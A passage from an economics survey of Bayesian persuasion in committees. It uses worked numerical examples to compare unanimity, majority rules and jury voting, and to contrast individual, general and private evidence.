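Bardhi and Guo show that under unanimity, the proposer does no worse if he must run a separate study for each member, with each result drawn independently of the others, as long as every study may take all the members' concerns into account. A committee therefore can't limit him with this requirement, even though it prevents him from coordinating the results directly.

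For a given profile θ, let aᵢ(θ) be the probability that member i's study recommends approval. Since the draws are independent, all the studies recommend approval with probability

a₁(θ) × a₂(θ) × … × aₙ(θ).

The proposer picks these numbers so that their product equals the a(θ) he would have chosen without the requirement. This step needs unanimity. His success rate and every member's condition for obeying "approve" depend only on the product, so they stay the same. He must also make sure that members obey "reject". If he wants a project to pass some of the time, he has the studies of the members for whom it is good always recommend approval and randomizes only the studies of those for whom it is bad, so only they can receive "reject". For profiles that he never wants to pass, he has every study recommend rejection, so that no single vote can change the outcome. In the example with thresholds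 20, 15 and about 10, under the policy that is best for member 3, a project that is bad only for member 2 would always get recommendations to approve from the studies of members 1 and 3, and would get one from member 2's study with probability 210/299.

The equivalence holds for any pattern of correlation and doesn't require exchangeable states, but it does rely on members who reason about being pivotal. For example, the earlier committee has thresholds 4, 2 and 1, and its project is good for all three members with probability 30% and bad for all three otherwise. The proposer wants a bad project to pass with probability 3/28, or about 10.7%. He can use one shared test that passes a bad project at that rate, or three independent tests that each pass a bad project 47.5% of the time, since 0.475³ is also about 10.7%.

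A favourable result on the shared test makes every member 80% sure that the project is good, and all of them approve. A favourable result on one independent test makes a member only 47% sure, which is too low even for the most lenient of the three. She approves only if she reasons that her vote matters when all three tests are favourable, which again makes her 80% sure. Strategic members therefore behave the same way under both schemes, while sincere members would reject every project that came with independent tests.

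When approval takes fewer than n votes, the product no longer determines the outcome. Under a two-out-of-three rule, for example, the proposer also cares how often exactly two members receive "approve", and independent draws limit his control over this. In an example from Kerman and colleagues with this rule and sincere members, the proposer wins approval 60% of the time with a public test, 58% if each member gets her own independent draw from the same test, and 75% with coordinated private messages.

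In *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, Wang (2015) studies members who all care about the same state. The proposer never does better, and may do worse, when each member privately sees a separate draw from a common test than when the evidence is public. This is consistent with Bardhi and Guo because the ranking covers every approval rule and every equilibrium, including those in which many members ignore their evidence. Under unanimity, the proposer does as well with the three independent tests above as with public evidence, in the equilibrium the proposer likes best. So a committee that votes by unanimity can't count on independent studies for protection if each study may still cover every member's concern.

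## The case for limiting each member's evidence to her own concern

Besides requiring independent studies, a committee could limit what each study covers, so that the regulator responsible for consumers receives evidence only about how consumers are treated. Bardhi and Guo note that the law often gives regulators separate areas of authority, usually justified as a way to keep agencies independent of one another. Their results suggest another argument for such limits, since a proposer who can use only individual evidence sometimes does best by giving the strictest member far better evidence than she needs.

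### What members learn from one another's tests

For individual evidence, Bardhi and Guo still assume that the members' states are exchangeable. They also assume affiliation, which roughly means that good news about one member's state is never bad news about another's. More exactly, any two profiles can be combined into two new ones: one in which a member's state is good if it is good in either original, and one in which it is good only if it is good in both. Affiliation requires the product of the new profiles' probabilities to be at least as large as the product of the original profiles' probabilities.

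The proposer's best test for each member passes every project that is good for her. If a test failed some of these projects, passing more of them would raise his success rate, make her more willing to approve and, because of affiliation, make her colleagues more optimistic when they suppose that she has approved. He therefore has only one number to choose for each member i, the share xᵢ of projects bad for her that her test passes.

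An unfavourable result proves that the project is bad for her, so she rejects. After a favourable result she also supposes, as always under unanimity, that all her colleagues have approved. She approves if

xᵢ ≤ (1/ℓᵢ) × P(good for i | the others approve) / P(bad for i | the others approve).

The last fraction is the odds that the project is good for her, given only that her colleagues approve. For a member who decides alone, the odds are p/(1 − p), which gives the same limit as before, p/((1 − p)ℓ). In a committee, the odds depend on the other members' tests. If the proposer makes one member's test more accurate, her approval becomes more convincing, and he can use laxer tests for everyone else.

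This link between the tests makes his problem harder to solve. A project that is bad for members 1 and 2 passes both their tests with probability x₁ × x₂, so his success rate and the obedience conditions contain products of the numbers he chooses, and the problem is no longer a linear programme.

### Unrelated and identical concerns

If the members' states are independent, a member learns nothing about her own concern from a colleague's approval, and the proposer has to persuade each member as if she were deciding alone. Suppose the members with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 have unrelated concerns, and the project is good for each of them with probability 30%. They approve with probabilities 37.5%, 45% and 60%, so the project passes with probability 0.375 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 10%.

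General evidence would give the proposer a 19.3% chance of approval. When he decides which other projects to pass, it lets him favour those that are good for the most lenient member, so he can satisfy her without lowering that chance. He cannot do this with individual tests, and she needs real evidence of her own. Yet the restriction benefits none of the members. All three expect a payoff of zero under individual tests, while the most lenient one could gain up to 0.064 under general evidence.

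If the members' states are identical, only the product of the three pass rates matters, and the strictest member's condition limits it to 3/28. One solution is to give her a test that passes 3 in 28 bad projects and give the others no information. The others then rubber-stamp, meaning they always approve and rely on her test. The proposer's success rate and the members' payoffs are the same as under general evidence.

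Bardhi and Guo prove that the two kinds of evidence also give the same result when members' concerns are almost identical. In the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, the correlation between concerns need not be especially high. The strictest member's approval leaves everyone 80% sure that the project is good for that member. The member with threshold 2 must be 66.7% sure that it is good for herself, and she will be if at least about 81% of the projects that are good for the strictest member are also good for her. The member with threshold 1 can be less sure. Above that level of overlap, the proposer only has to persuade the strictest member, and the other two approve without further evidence.

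### Strict, partly informed and rubber-stamping members

Between these extremes, the proposer always has a best policy in which stricter members get more accurate tests. Suppose a strict member has a less accurate test than a lenient colleague, and the proposer swaps them. The lenient member will follow her new test, because it was good enough for someone stricter. The strict member now learns less from her colleague's approval, but she learns more from her own test, which matters more because it is about her own concern. She will therefore follow her new test too, and the swap leaves the proposer no worse off.

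The best policy divides the committee into three groups, any of which can be empty. The strictest members may learn exactly whether the project is good for them, those in the middle get partial information, and the most lenient approve automatically.

At least one member's expected payoff is zero, since otherwise the proposer would loosen one of the tests. Bardhi and Guo also show, under a slightly stronger form of affiliation, that at most one of the partly informed members can gain, and that she must be the strictest of them. The members who gain are therefore the strictest, because the proposer uses their accurate tests to persuade the others, and the most lenient, because they approve based on tests that would have satisfied a stricter member.

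Only one member of the middle group gains because a small cut in a test's pass rate for bad projects matters more when that rate is already low. Reducing the rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of bad projects that pass, while reducing it from 61% to 60% hardly changes the number. If the proposer gives any member better evidence than she requires, he should therefore concentrate the extra accuracy in a test that is already strict.

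### An example in which the strictest member learns everything

In an example from Bardhi and Guo, three members have thresholds of 41, 40 and 39. Out of 75,000 projects, 18,000 are good for all three members and 54,000 are bad for all three. Each pair of members has 300 projects that are good only for those two, and each member has 700 that are good only for her. The proposer's best individual tests pass none of the projects bad for the strictest member, 60.6% of those bad for the member with threshold 40, and 64.4% of those bad for the member with threshold 39.

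The obedience condition of the member with threshold 40 is easy to check by hand. The approved projects that are good for her are the 18,000 that suit everyone and 64.4% of the 300 that are bad only for the most lenient member, or 18,193 in all. Those that are bad for her come from two groups:

- 60.6% of the 300 projects that are bad only for her, or 182.
- 60.6% × 64.4% of the 700 that are good only for the strictest member, or 273.

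That makes 455 bad projects, and 40 × 455 is 18,200, which equals 18,193 apart from rounding, so she is exactly indifferent. She also depends heavily on her strict colleague, because her own favourable result alone would make her about 36% sure that the project was good for her, and she needs to be 97.6% sure.

The next table compares these tests with two alternatives. In the first, the proposer still uses individual tests but makes each as lax as its member will tolerate, with pass rates of about 16%, 19% and 21%. In the second, he uses general evidence.

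| Project is good for | Number | Best individual tests | Individual tests, all members indifferent | Best general evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Exactly two | 900 | 375 | 169 | 900 |
| Exactly one | 2,100 | 273 | 73 | 251 |
| None | 54,000 | 0 | 348 | 0 |
| **Total passed** | **75,000** | **18,648** | **18,590** | **19,151** |
| **Probability of approval** | | **24.9%** | **24.8%** | **25.5%** |

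The general-evidence figure follows from counting how many bad projects each member tolerates. Out of T approved projects, at most T/42 can be bad for the strictest member, T/41 for the next and T/40 for the most lenient. The proposer does best by first passing the 900 projects that are bad for only one member. He then passes projects that are bad for two until he has used up everyone's tolerance, which happens when

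T(1/42 + 1/41 + 1/40) = 900 + 2(T − 18,900).

The solution is T ≈ 19,151. All three members are then indifferent, and none of them gains anything from the evidence.

Individual tests lower the proposer's success rate by less than one percentage point, but they greatly change the outcome for the strictest member. Every approved project is good for her, so her expected payoff is 0.249. This is slightly more than the 0.24 she would get if a test revealed all three states, because the committee would then approve only the 18,000 projects that suit everyone. Her two colleagues get zero under both general and individual evidence. With individual tests, the number of approved projects that are bad for at least one member falls from 1,151 to 648.

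### Why the proposer gives more evidence than he has to

When all three members are indifferent, 348 of the approved projects are bad for everyone, and each of these counts toward the bad projects that every member will tolerate. Once the strictest member knows her own state, she blocks all 348. The other two can then tolerate more of the projects she lets through, so the proposer can triple the pass rates of their tests. He loses the projects that are bad for the strictest member but gains more approvals among the rest.

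His net gain is only 58 projects out of 75,000. He gives the strictest member a payoff of 0.249 to raise his own success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small extra cost for a more accurate test could change his mind. The example shows that over-informing can be optimal, but it gives no reason to think the incentive is strong.

The proposer never over-informs anyone on a committee of two. The supplement to Bardhi and Guo's paper proves this with a short calculation. Suppose the stricter member has better evidence than she needs, so that only her lenient colleague is indifferent. Of the approved projects, those that are good for the colleague must then outnumber those that are bad for her by exactly ℓ₂ to 1, and the proposer's success rate is

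(1 + 1/ℓ₂) × [P(good for both) + x₁ × P(good for the colleague only)].

This rises with x₁, so he loosens the stricter member's test until she is indifferent too. With a third member, he also has the option of making the strictest member's test more accurate so that he can loosen the second member's. Some of the extra projects this lets through are good for the third member, who is the most lenient. In the example, the number of approved projects that are good for her rises from about 18,126 to 18,182. More generally, extra accuracy in one test helps to persuade all the other members, so it is worth more to the proposer when the committee is larger.

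If concerns are nearly independent, one member's approval reveals so little about the others' concerns that giving her more evidence than she needs would lose more approvals than it gains, so all members end up indifferent between approving and rejecting. If concerns are very highly correlated, the proposer does not need to reveal any member's state completely, because the others will rubber-stamp the project even when that member's evidence is far from complete. Full revelation would also limit his success rate to p, since a member who knows her own state approves only projects that are good for her. He gets a higher rate, p(1 + 1/ℓ₁), by persuading the strictest member as if she were alone.

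Bardhi and Guo work out where the boundaries lie for large committees whose members all have the same threshold ℓ, greater than 1. Each project has an overall quality, good or bad, that nobody observes, and each member's own state matches it with probability λ, independently of the others. With a threshold of 4 and a 30% chance that a project is good for any given member, λ can range from 0.7, where the members' states are independent, to 1, where they are identical. The best policy then changes as follows:

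| Match between a member's state and overall quality | Best individual tests for a large committee |
|---|---|
| λ up to 0.8 | The same partly informative test for everyone |
| 0.8 to about 0.936 | One or more members learn their states fully, one gets partial information, the rest rubber-stamp |
| Above about 0.936 | One member gets partial information, the rest rubber-stamp |

The lower boundary is ℓ/(1 + ℓ), the cutoff a member needs for approval. Even a member certain that the overall quality is good would be only λ sure that the project is good for her, so if λ is below this cutoff, no evidence about her colleagues' concerns can make her rubber-stamp. The upper boundary is the larger solution of λ(1 − λ) = p/(1 + ℓ). At that point, learning that the project is good for one colleague is just enough to make a member approve. Between the boundaries, the weaker the correlation, the more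 members must learn their states before the others will follow them. One fully informed member and one partly informed member are enough until λ falls to about 0.861.

Above the upper boundary, the partly informed member still gets slightly better evidence than she needs. Her colleagues are as strict as she is but learn about their own concerns only indirectly, so evidence just strong enough to persuade her would not persuade them. If members have different thresholds and their concerns are close enough to identical, this reason no longer applies either, and the strictest member is indifferent.

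### Who prefers individual evidence

Under unanimity, the proposer never prefers individual evidence, because he can reproduce any set of individual tests when general evidence is allowed. The strictest member never prefers general evidence, because it always leaves her with a payoff of zero. Nor does any other member whose payoff is zero under all of the proposer's best general policies.

More lenient members may prefer either general or individual evidence. In the earlier example with thresholds 20, 15 and about 10 and three unrelated concerns, the most lenient member gains about 0.019 if the proposer picks the general policy that is best for her. With individual tests she gains nothing, although the proposer's success rate falls only from 91.0% to 89.8%. Bardhi and Guo report that in another example the most lenient member strictly prefers individual evidence, even if the proposer would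 otherwise choose a general policy that does not harm members needlessly. Under weaker approval rules all members prefer individual evidence, but a unanimity committee might not agree to require it.

The size of the proposer's loss depends on how the concerns are related. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a related problem in which a single decision-maker adds up the values of a project's parts, and a separate source reports on each part. In one example, each of two independent parts is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 2, and the decision-maker accepts if she expects a total of at least zero. Joint evidence can group the case where both parts are good with the two cases where only one is. The average total across these three cases is zero, so she accepts 75% of the time. With separate reports, the proposer can get her to accept at most 60% of the time, which he does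 by having one source report nothing and relying on the other.

Jia and colleagues show that, for any two independent parts, separate reports achieve at least the square of the probability that joint evidence would achieve, and that no better general guarantee exists. With more parts, the guarantee is a fixed fraction of that square, regardless of their number. But if the parts are correlated, the proposer can lose almost everything. Bardhi and Guo find instead that high correlation removes the loss, but in a different setting. Their members have concerns that tend to move together, and each member cares only about her own. Jia and colleagues allow any pattern of correlation and have one person weigh the parts against each other.

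### Adding members

As with general evidence, a larger unanimity committee never helps the proposer. The reason is less obvious here, because a member who leaves takes her test with her, and her colleagues may have been relying on it. Bardhi and Guo show that the proposer can always make up for the loss. He reassigns the tests among the remaining members so that the laxest one is left over. He then loosens that test step by step while tightening another, which keeps everyone obedient and does not lower his success rate. Eventually the leftover test passes everything, so dropping it makes no difference.

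How much an extra member lowers the persuader's success rate depends on how correlated the members' concerns are. If the concerns are independent and everyone has a threshold of 4 and a 30% prior, each new member multiplies his success rate by 0.375. In the large committees described above, once λ exceeds about 0.936, new members approve automatically and don't change his success rate.

The result also depends on members being able to absorb evidence without effort. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) considers members who must exert effort to examine what the proposer offers, and finds that adding a second member can help the proposer. A pessimist who would never investigate may follow the decision of a more open-minded colleague who does. For members who can exert effort to find their own evidence, *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) argues for leaving the decision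 to the most demanding member alone.

### When members cannot see one another's tests

So far every member has known how all the tests work. The members with thresholds 40 and 39 accept lax tests only because they know the strictest member's test is perfect. If each member could see only the design of her own test, the proposer would be tempted to secretly loosen the strictest member's test while the others went on trusting it.

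The strictest member would notice the change, and she could try to prevent it by threatening to reject any project that came with a different test from the one she expected. Bardhi and Guo point out that this threat is not always credible. If the new test is accurate enough, she will want to obey it whatever she suspects about the tests her colleagues received. Her worst suspicion is that they approve only projects that are bad for both of them. There are 700 such projects that are good for her and 54,000 that are bad for her, so with a threshold of 41 she would still obey any test with

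x₁ < 700 / (41 × 54,000) ≈ 0.00032.

The proposer can therefore always let through about 1 in 3,200 of the projects that are bad for the member without losing her approval, so full revelation cannot be sustained. A test at about that limit can be sustained, because the member can credibly refuse anything laxer. By this reasoning, she would still get nearly perfect evidence.

Another example from Bardhi and Guo shows that over-informing can survive unchanged. The projects are the same, but the thresholds are 31, 30 and 24. The best individual tests let through about 0.3% of the projects that are bad for the strictest member and 51.6% of those that are bad for the second strictest, while the most lenient member approves every project. The project passes about 25.2% of the time. The proposer has no reason to make the strictest member's test more accurate, because he cannot loosen the most lenient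 member's test, which is already completely uninformative.

In this case the limit is 700 / (31 × 54,000), or about 0.00042, and the strictest member's pass rate of 0.003 is well above it. She can credibly threaten to reject if the proposer loosens her test, so he doesn't loosen it. Only about 1 in 200 of the approved projects is bad for her, although she would have accepted 1 in 32, and her expected payoff is about 0.21.

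## Private messages under majority and supermajority rules

Under unanimity, a proposer gains nothing by approaching members in private. But Bardhi and Guo prove that if a project can pass with even one member against it, a proposer who can base private messages on general evidence wins approval with a probability as close to 1 as he likes, whatever the members' thresholds of doubt. A rule that requires nine votes out of ten therefore protects the committee no better than a rule that requires one. A supermajority rule is at least a partial safeguard when evidence is public, because a higher requirement usually makes the proposer supply better evidence. When messages are private, raising the requirement helps only if it reaches unanimity, and this is the best argument for treating unanimity as the only real check.

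### Why one dissent matters so much

The proposer benefits whenever at least k members vote yes. A strategic member who receives "approve" only considers the cases in which exactly k members, including herself, receive it. Under unanimity (k = n), a project passes only in those cases, so every bad project that passes makes the obedience condition harder to satisfy for each member it would harm. When k is less than n, a project can pass with k + 1 or more yes votes. No single vote then changes the outcome, so the project doesn't affect any member's obedience condition. The proposer can therefore get nearly all the bad projects approved by sending "approve" to more than k members.

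The sender could always recommend approval to everyone and supply no evidence. No member would ever be pivotal, so none would have a reason to obey or disobey. Bardhi and Guo instead look for schemes in which every member is sometimes pivotal and strictly prefers to follow her recommendation.

Their simplest example has two members and requires one vote. The probabilities depend on a small number ε, and for ε = 1% they are as follows:

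| Project is good for | Neither receives "approve" | Only member 1 does | Only member 2 does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 97.99% |
| Member 1 only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.97% |
| Member 2 only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.97% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98.98% |

Suppose the four kinds of project are equally common, so that a million projects include 250,000 of each.

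- If member 1 receives "approve", her vote matters only when member 2 receives "reject". This happens for 2,500 projects that are good for both members and for 25 of each other kind. Of these, 2,525 are good for member 1 and 50 are bad for her, so she approves if her threshold of doubt is 50 or less.
- If she receives "reject", her vote matters only when member 2 also receives "reject". This happens for 2,500 projects that are bad for both members and for 25 of each other kind. Now 2,525 are bad for her and 50 are good, so she rejects.

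Member 2 is in the same position. The project fails only if both receive "reject", which happens 2,575 times in a million, so 99.7% of projects pass. A smaller ε brings this rate closer to 100% and makes each member more confident when her vote matters.

### Two votes out of three

The same approach works for the committee with thresholds of doubt 4, 2 and 1 if all three members share the same concern and two votes are enough. The proposer almost always recommends approval to all three members. He makes sure that exactly two receive "approve" only if the project is good, and that exactly one does only if it is bad. Out of 100,000 projects, his messages might be:

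| Members who receive "approve" | Good projects | Bad projects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 29,700 | 69,700 | Passes |
| Exactly two (100 projects for each pair) | 300 | 0 | Passes |
| Exactly one (100 projects for each member) | 0 | 300 | Fails |

If the strictest member receives "approve", she is pivotal when exactly one colleague also receives it. This happens for 200 good projects and no bad ones, so her obedience condition, 200 ≥ 4 × 0, holds. If she receives "reject", she is pivotal when exactly one colleague receives "approve". This happens for 200 bad projects and no good ones, so she strictly prefers to reject. Her threshold does not affect either result, and the same reasoning applies to the other two members.

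The project passes 99.7% of the time, compared with 45% when all the evidence is public. The members with thresholds 1, 2 and 4 expect to lose about 0.4, 1.1 and 2.5 respectively. If the committee required unanimity and the proposer sent the same messages, each member would be pivotal when all three received "approve". Only 30% of the projects that get three "approve" messages are good, so all three members would reject, and the proposer would have to return to a scheme under which the project passes 37.5% of the time.

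For any k below n, the proposer sends "approve" to exactly k members only when the project is good, to exactly k − 1 only when it is bad, and to everyone in nearly all other cases. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) describes how a proposer could use the same rare splits to make the committee choose wrongly. In most other cases, he would recommend rejection to everyone if the project is good and approval to everyone if it is bad. Members would still follow their recommendations, so the committee would reject nearly every good project and approve nearly every bad one. The paper's main result extends this power to large elections in which voters have private preferences and some information of their own. In one of its numerical examples, the persuader gets the outcome he wants 93% of the time with just 11 voters.

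In the regulatory case, Bardhi and Guo conclude that a rule short of unanimity provides no check if the industry can brief each regulator privately and on every aspect of a project. They recommend unanimity whenever both conditions hold.

### Independent studies and individual evidence

These schemes rely on coordinated messages, but Bardhi and Guo show that requiring independent studies usually fails to prevent certain approval if every study may cover all the members' concerns. In their two-member example, the studies could recommend approval with these probabilities:

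| Project is good for | Member 1's study | Member 2's study |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Member 1 only | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Member 2 only | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Neither | 90% | 90% |

If member 1 receives "approve" and her colleague does not, the project is most likely good for member 1 alone. If all kinds of project are equally common, about 11 in 12 such projects are good for her. If both members receive "reject", the project is almost certainly bad for both, because this happens with 1% of projects that are bad for both and at most 0.01% of projects of any other kind. Again, 99.7% of projects pass.

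The members' different interests produce the splits, so the proposer no longer has to arrange them directly. When a project suits exactly as many members as the rule requires, he recommends approval to those members, much as he targets different majorities when the evidence is public. This works only if some projects are good for some members and bad for others. If all members share the same state, an independent study can cover only a member's own concern, and approval can no longer be certain.

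Individual evidence cannot make approval certain for any pattern of concerns that Bardhi and Guo consider. If it did, the project would pass even when it was bad for everyone. Since the test results are independent, at least k members would have to approve whatever their own states, so they would learn nothing from their tests. With k members always approving, each of them is pivotal only when everyone outside the group rejects. If the members' states are affiliated, those rejections never make the project more likely to be good for her. She would reject without evidence, so she would also reject here, which contradicts the assumption that she always approves.

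For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, the proposer can still win 45% of the time with individual tests, as he can with public evidence. He gives the member with threshold 2 the test he would use if she were alone, and gives the others no information. The member with threshold 1 always approves and the member with threshold 4 always rejects, so the outcome depends on how the remaining member votes after seeing her test result. All three members do much better than with coordinated private messages, although the strictest still expects to lose 0.3.

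Bardhi and Guo prove that all members strictly prefer individual evidence under every rule short of unanimity, whereas under unanimity they can disagree. At least one member must approve more often when the project is good for her, and her vote must sometimes change the outcome. Because the members' concerns tend to move together, her selectivity benefits the others too. Bardhi and Guo do not work out the proposer's best individual tests for these rules, so how much the restriction to individual evidence protects members in general is unknown.

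### When surplus votes are unavailable or costly

Near-certain approval also depends on messages that can make a project look worse when more members are told to approve it. In the scheme for three members, a project is certainly good if exactly two members are told to approve it, but only 30% likely to be good if all three are. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, rule this out by requiring that additional "approve" messages never make a project look worse. They argue that this requirement is natural if the proposer has a stock of simple, independent tests and chooses which of them to show each member.

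Under this restriction the proposer has no use for surplus votes. He relies on minimal winning coalitions, which are groups with exactly as many members as the rule requires, and he mixes several of them. Applied to 1,000 projects and the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, Chan and colleagues' formulas for a two-vote rule give this scheme:

| Members who receive "approve" | Good projects | Bad projects |
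|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 1 and 2 | 180 | 150 |
| Thresholds 2 and 4 | 120 | 0 |
| Thresholds 1 and 4 | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody | 0 | 520 |

With private messages, the project passes 48% of the time, slightly more often than with public evidence. A public test would persuade the members with thresholds 1 and 2 to approve all 300 good projects and 150 bad ones. The member with threshold 1 would have accepted 300 bad ones, so she would still approve the 150 if she were shown fewer good projects. The proposer therefore shows 120 of the good projects to the strictest member instead, who will then approve 30 bad ones as well.

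Each member is indifferent between approving and rejecting when she receives "approve". The most lenient member receives it for 180 good and 180 bad projects, the middle one for 300 good and 150 bad, and the strictest for 120 good and 30 bad. None of them knows which coalition she is in. If the strictest member knew her partner was the most lenient one, she would know the project was bad.

Chan and colleagues prove that approval cannot be certain under this restriction if every member needs persuading. They note that without it, the proposer's success rate can come arbitrarily close to 1, in line with Bardhi and Guo's result. The proposer can use a scheme like the one above 1% of the time and recommend approval to everyone the other 99%, and members can't tell which situation they are in.

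*Pivotal persuasion*, a later paper by Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), replaces the restriction with a personal cost of voting yes under majority rule. A legislator might, for example, have to defend an unpopular vote at home. Because members bear this cost even when their yes votes are surplus, the proposer loses his easiest way of passing bad projects. He still does better with private messages than with public ones, because he can exploit differences in the members' costs. Members with low costs vote yes on bad projects more often than members with high costs. But he cannot guarantee approval if no member, deciding alone, would approve without persuasion.

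All these results seem to conflict with Wang's finding that private evidence never helps the proposer and may hurt him. The findings differ because Wang's proposer can use only separate draws from one common test with two possible results. He can't give a lenient member a laxer test or coordinate the members' results, so he can't reserve exact splits for good projects. If good projects always pass the test, for instance, the members can receive different results only when the project is bad.

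For the committee of three under a two-vote rule, the best such test passes every good project and 46% of bad ones. The strictest member always rejects, and the other two approve when their own draws are favourable. A bad project gets past both with probability 0.46², or about 21%, so the overall success rate is 45%, the same as with public evidence. However, a favourable draw on its own makes a member only 48% sure that the project is good. The same test therefore has another equilibrium in which everyone rejects, which a public test does not.

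The table compares the proposer's highest success rates with this committee:

| Evidence | Two votes needed | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws from one common test | 45% | 37.5% |
| Public evidence | 45% | 37.5% |
| Coordinated private messages, with extra "approve" messages never bad news | 48% | 37.5% |
| Coordinated private messages without restriction | Almost 100% | 37.5% |

Under a two-vote rule, the proposer's success rate depends far more on what he may send than on whether he sends it privately. Under unanimity, neither affects his success rate.

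### How firm the members' incentives are

In the scheme that passes 99.7% of projects, a member who receives "approve" is pivotal for only 200 of the 99,700 projects for which she receives it. She might not base her vote on such rare cases. A sincere member would reject the project, because "approve" leaves her only 30% sure that it is good. To exclude trivial equilibria, Kerman and colleagues look for the proposer's best scheme among those in which sincere voting is also an equilibrium. They find that no member is ever pivotal in that scheme under any rule short of unanimity.

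Bardhi and Guo answer that making approval certain does not require members to be indifferent. Any scheme that makes approval certain has another close to it in which every possible set of recommendations sometimes occurs, and each member is sometimes pivotal after either message and strictly prefers to obey. The scheme for three members has plenty of room for such changes. The strictest member's "approve" matters for 200 good projects, and the proposer could add as many as 49 bad ones to these cases while she still strictly preferred to obey.

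He could also make yes votes pivotal more often. Suppose he recommends every good project to exactly two members, with 10,000 projects for each pair, and leaves his messages about bad projects unchanged. The good projects still pass and the success rate stays at 99.7%, but a member who receives "approve" is now pivotal 22% of the time. He cannot do the same for "reject", because the project fails whenever a recommendation to reject is decisive, and such cases must be rare if nearly every project is to pass.

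Heese and Lauermann explain why the strict incentives require private messages. If the proposer published his recommendations, following them would still be an equilibrium. But whenever all three members received "approve", they would know that no single vote could change the outcome, so they would be indifferent about how to vote. Alonso and Câmara assume that indifferent members vote for the outcome they prefer, which defeats the scheme. With private messages, a member cannot tell whether she is in one of the few cases where her vote matters, so her reason for obeying in those cases makes her obey in all of them.

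The committee may play a different equilibrium even if each member has a strict incentive to follow the proposer's recommendations when the others do. The messages in the original three-member scheme leave each member at most about 33% sure that the project is good, and even the most lenient member needs to be 50% sure. A member who expects her colleagues to reject everything apart from occasional random mistakes should therefore reject too, so universal rejection is also an equilibrium. It gives every member a payoff of 0, which all three prefer to their losses in the proposer's favourite equilibrium. His near-certain success rate depends on the members expecting one another to follow his recommendations.

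## The case against unanimity when members hold their own information

So far the members have known only what the proposer chose to show them. In an older line of research, there is no proposer, each member has a private signal, and unanimity does badly. This research grew out of the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more likely than any one person to pick the better of two options. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) observed that most proofs of the theorem assume sincere voting, and showed that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium even if all the members want the same outcome.

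For example, suppose three members decide by majority, each has a threshold of doubt of 1, and good and bad projects are equally common. A good project gives each member a favourable signal 90% of the time, and a bad project does so 40% of the time, independently across members. A member who decided alone would follow her signal. But if her two colleagues vote sincerely on 1,000 good and 1,000 bad projects, they split, making her pivotal, on 180 of the good projects and 480 of the bad ones. Among these, she has a favourable signal for 162 good projects and 192 bad ones, so she should reject even when her signal is favourable.

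Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, defend sincere voting by adding voters who don't care about the result and vote almost at random. If nobody knows how many of these voters there are, a tie is mainly evidence that there are a lot of them and little evidence of which option is better, so sincere voting can be an equilibrium again. But their result is for majority elections with many voters, so it doesn't justify sincere voting in a small committee that must agree.

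### A jury that must agree

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied pivotal reasoning to juries. In the terms used for committees, convicting is approving, and convicting an innocent defendant is a false approval. In the paper's model, requiring unanimity to convict can make juries more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. People often defend unanimous verdicts as a way to protect the innocent, accepting that more of the guilty will go free.

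Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that each of twelve jurors privately receives a sign of guilt or innocence that is correct 80% of the time. Each juror has a threshold of doubt of 9, meaning she wants to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting. If the other eleven voted sincerely, a juror with a sign of innocence would be pivotal only when all eleven had signs of guilt. Her sign cancels one of theirs, and the remaining ten put the odds of guilt at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so she should vote to convict.

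If every juror reasoned this way and always convicted, however, the others' votes would tell her nothing, and she should go back to following her own sign. In equilibrium, jurors with a sign of guilt vote to convict, and those with a sign of innocence do so with some probability m. Each juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability G = r + (1 − r)m and an innocent one with probability I = (1 − r) + rm. A juror with a sign of innocence must be indifferent when she is pivotal, so

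(G/I)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − r)/r = ℓ.

The first factor is the evidence of guilt in the other n − 1 votes, and the second is her own sign of innocence. Writing R for (ℓr/(1 − r))^(1/(n − 1)), the value that G/I must take, gives

m = (r − R(1 − r)) / (Rr − (1 − r)).

This holds when the result lies between 0 and 1. For the jury of twelve, R is 36^(1/11), or about 1.385, and m is about 0.58. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant 66.1% of the time and a guilty one 91.5% of the time. All twelve vote to convict an innocent defendant 0.69% of the time and a guilty one only 34.5% of the time.

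| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 votes of 12 | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| Unanimity, if jurors voted sincerely | Almost none | 93.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors, very large jury | 0.84% | 69.7% |

Sincere voting is an equilibrium when conviction requires seven votes. If a juror's vote is pivotal, her colleagues have six signs of guilt and five of innocence. Her own sign then either raises the odds of guilt to 16 to 1, above the 9 to 1 she requires to convict, or lowers them to even. Seven is also the smallest number of signs of guilt that would justify conviction if the jurors pooled everything they knew. Sincere voting is not an equilibrium when any other number of votes is required.

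Adding jurors doesn't help under unanimity, because each new one makes the others readier to convict. As the jury grows, m approaches 1 and the average number of votes to acquit an innocent defendant settles at about 4.8. The chance that there are none at all settles at

(ℓr/(1 − r))^(−r/(2r − 1)),

or 0.84% here. A jury of four would convict only 0.36% of innocent defendants, so a larger jury can be worse for them. In *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, the persistence of this error goes by the name of the Jury Paradox. Under a rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of all of them, both errors vanish as the jury grows.

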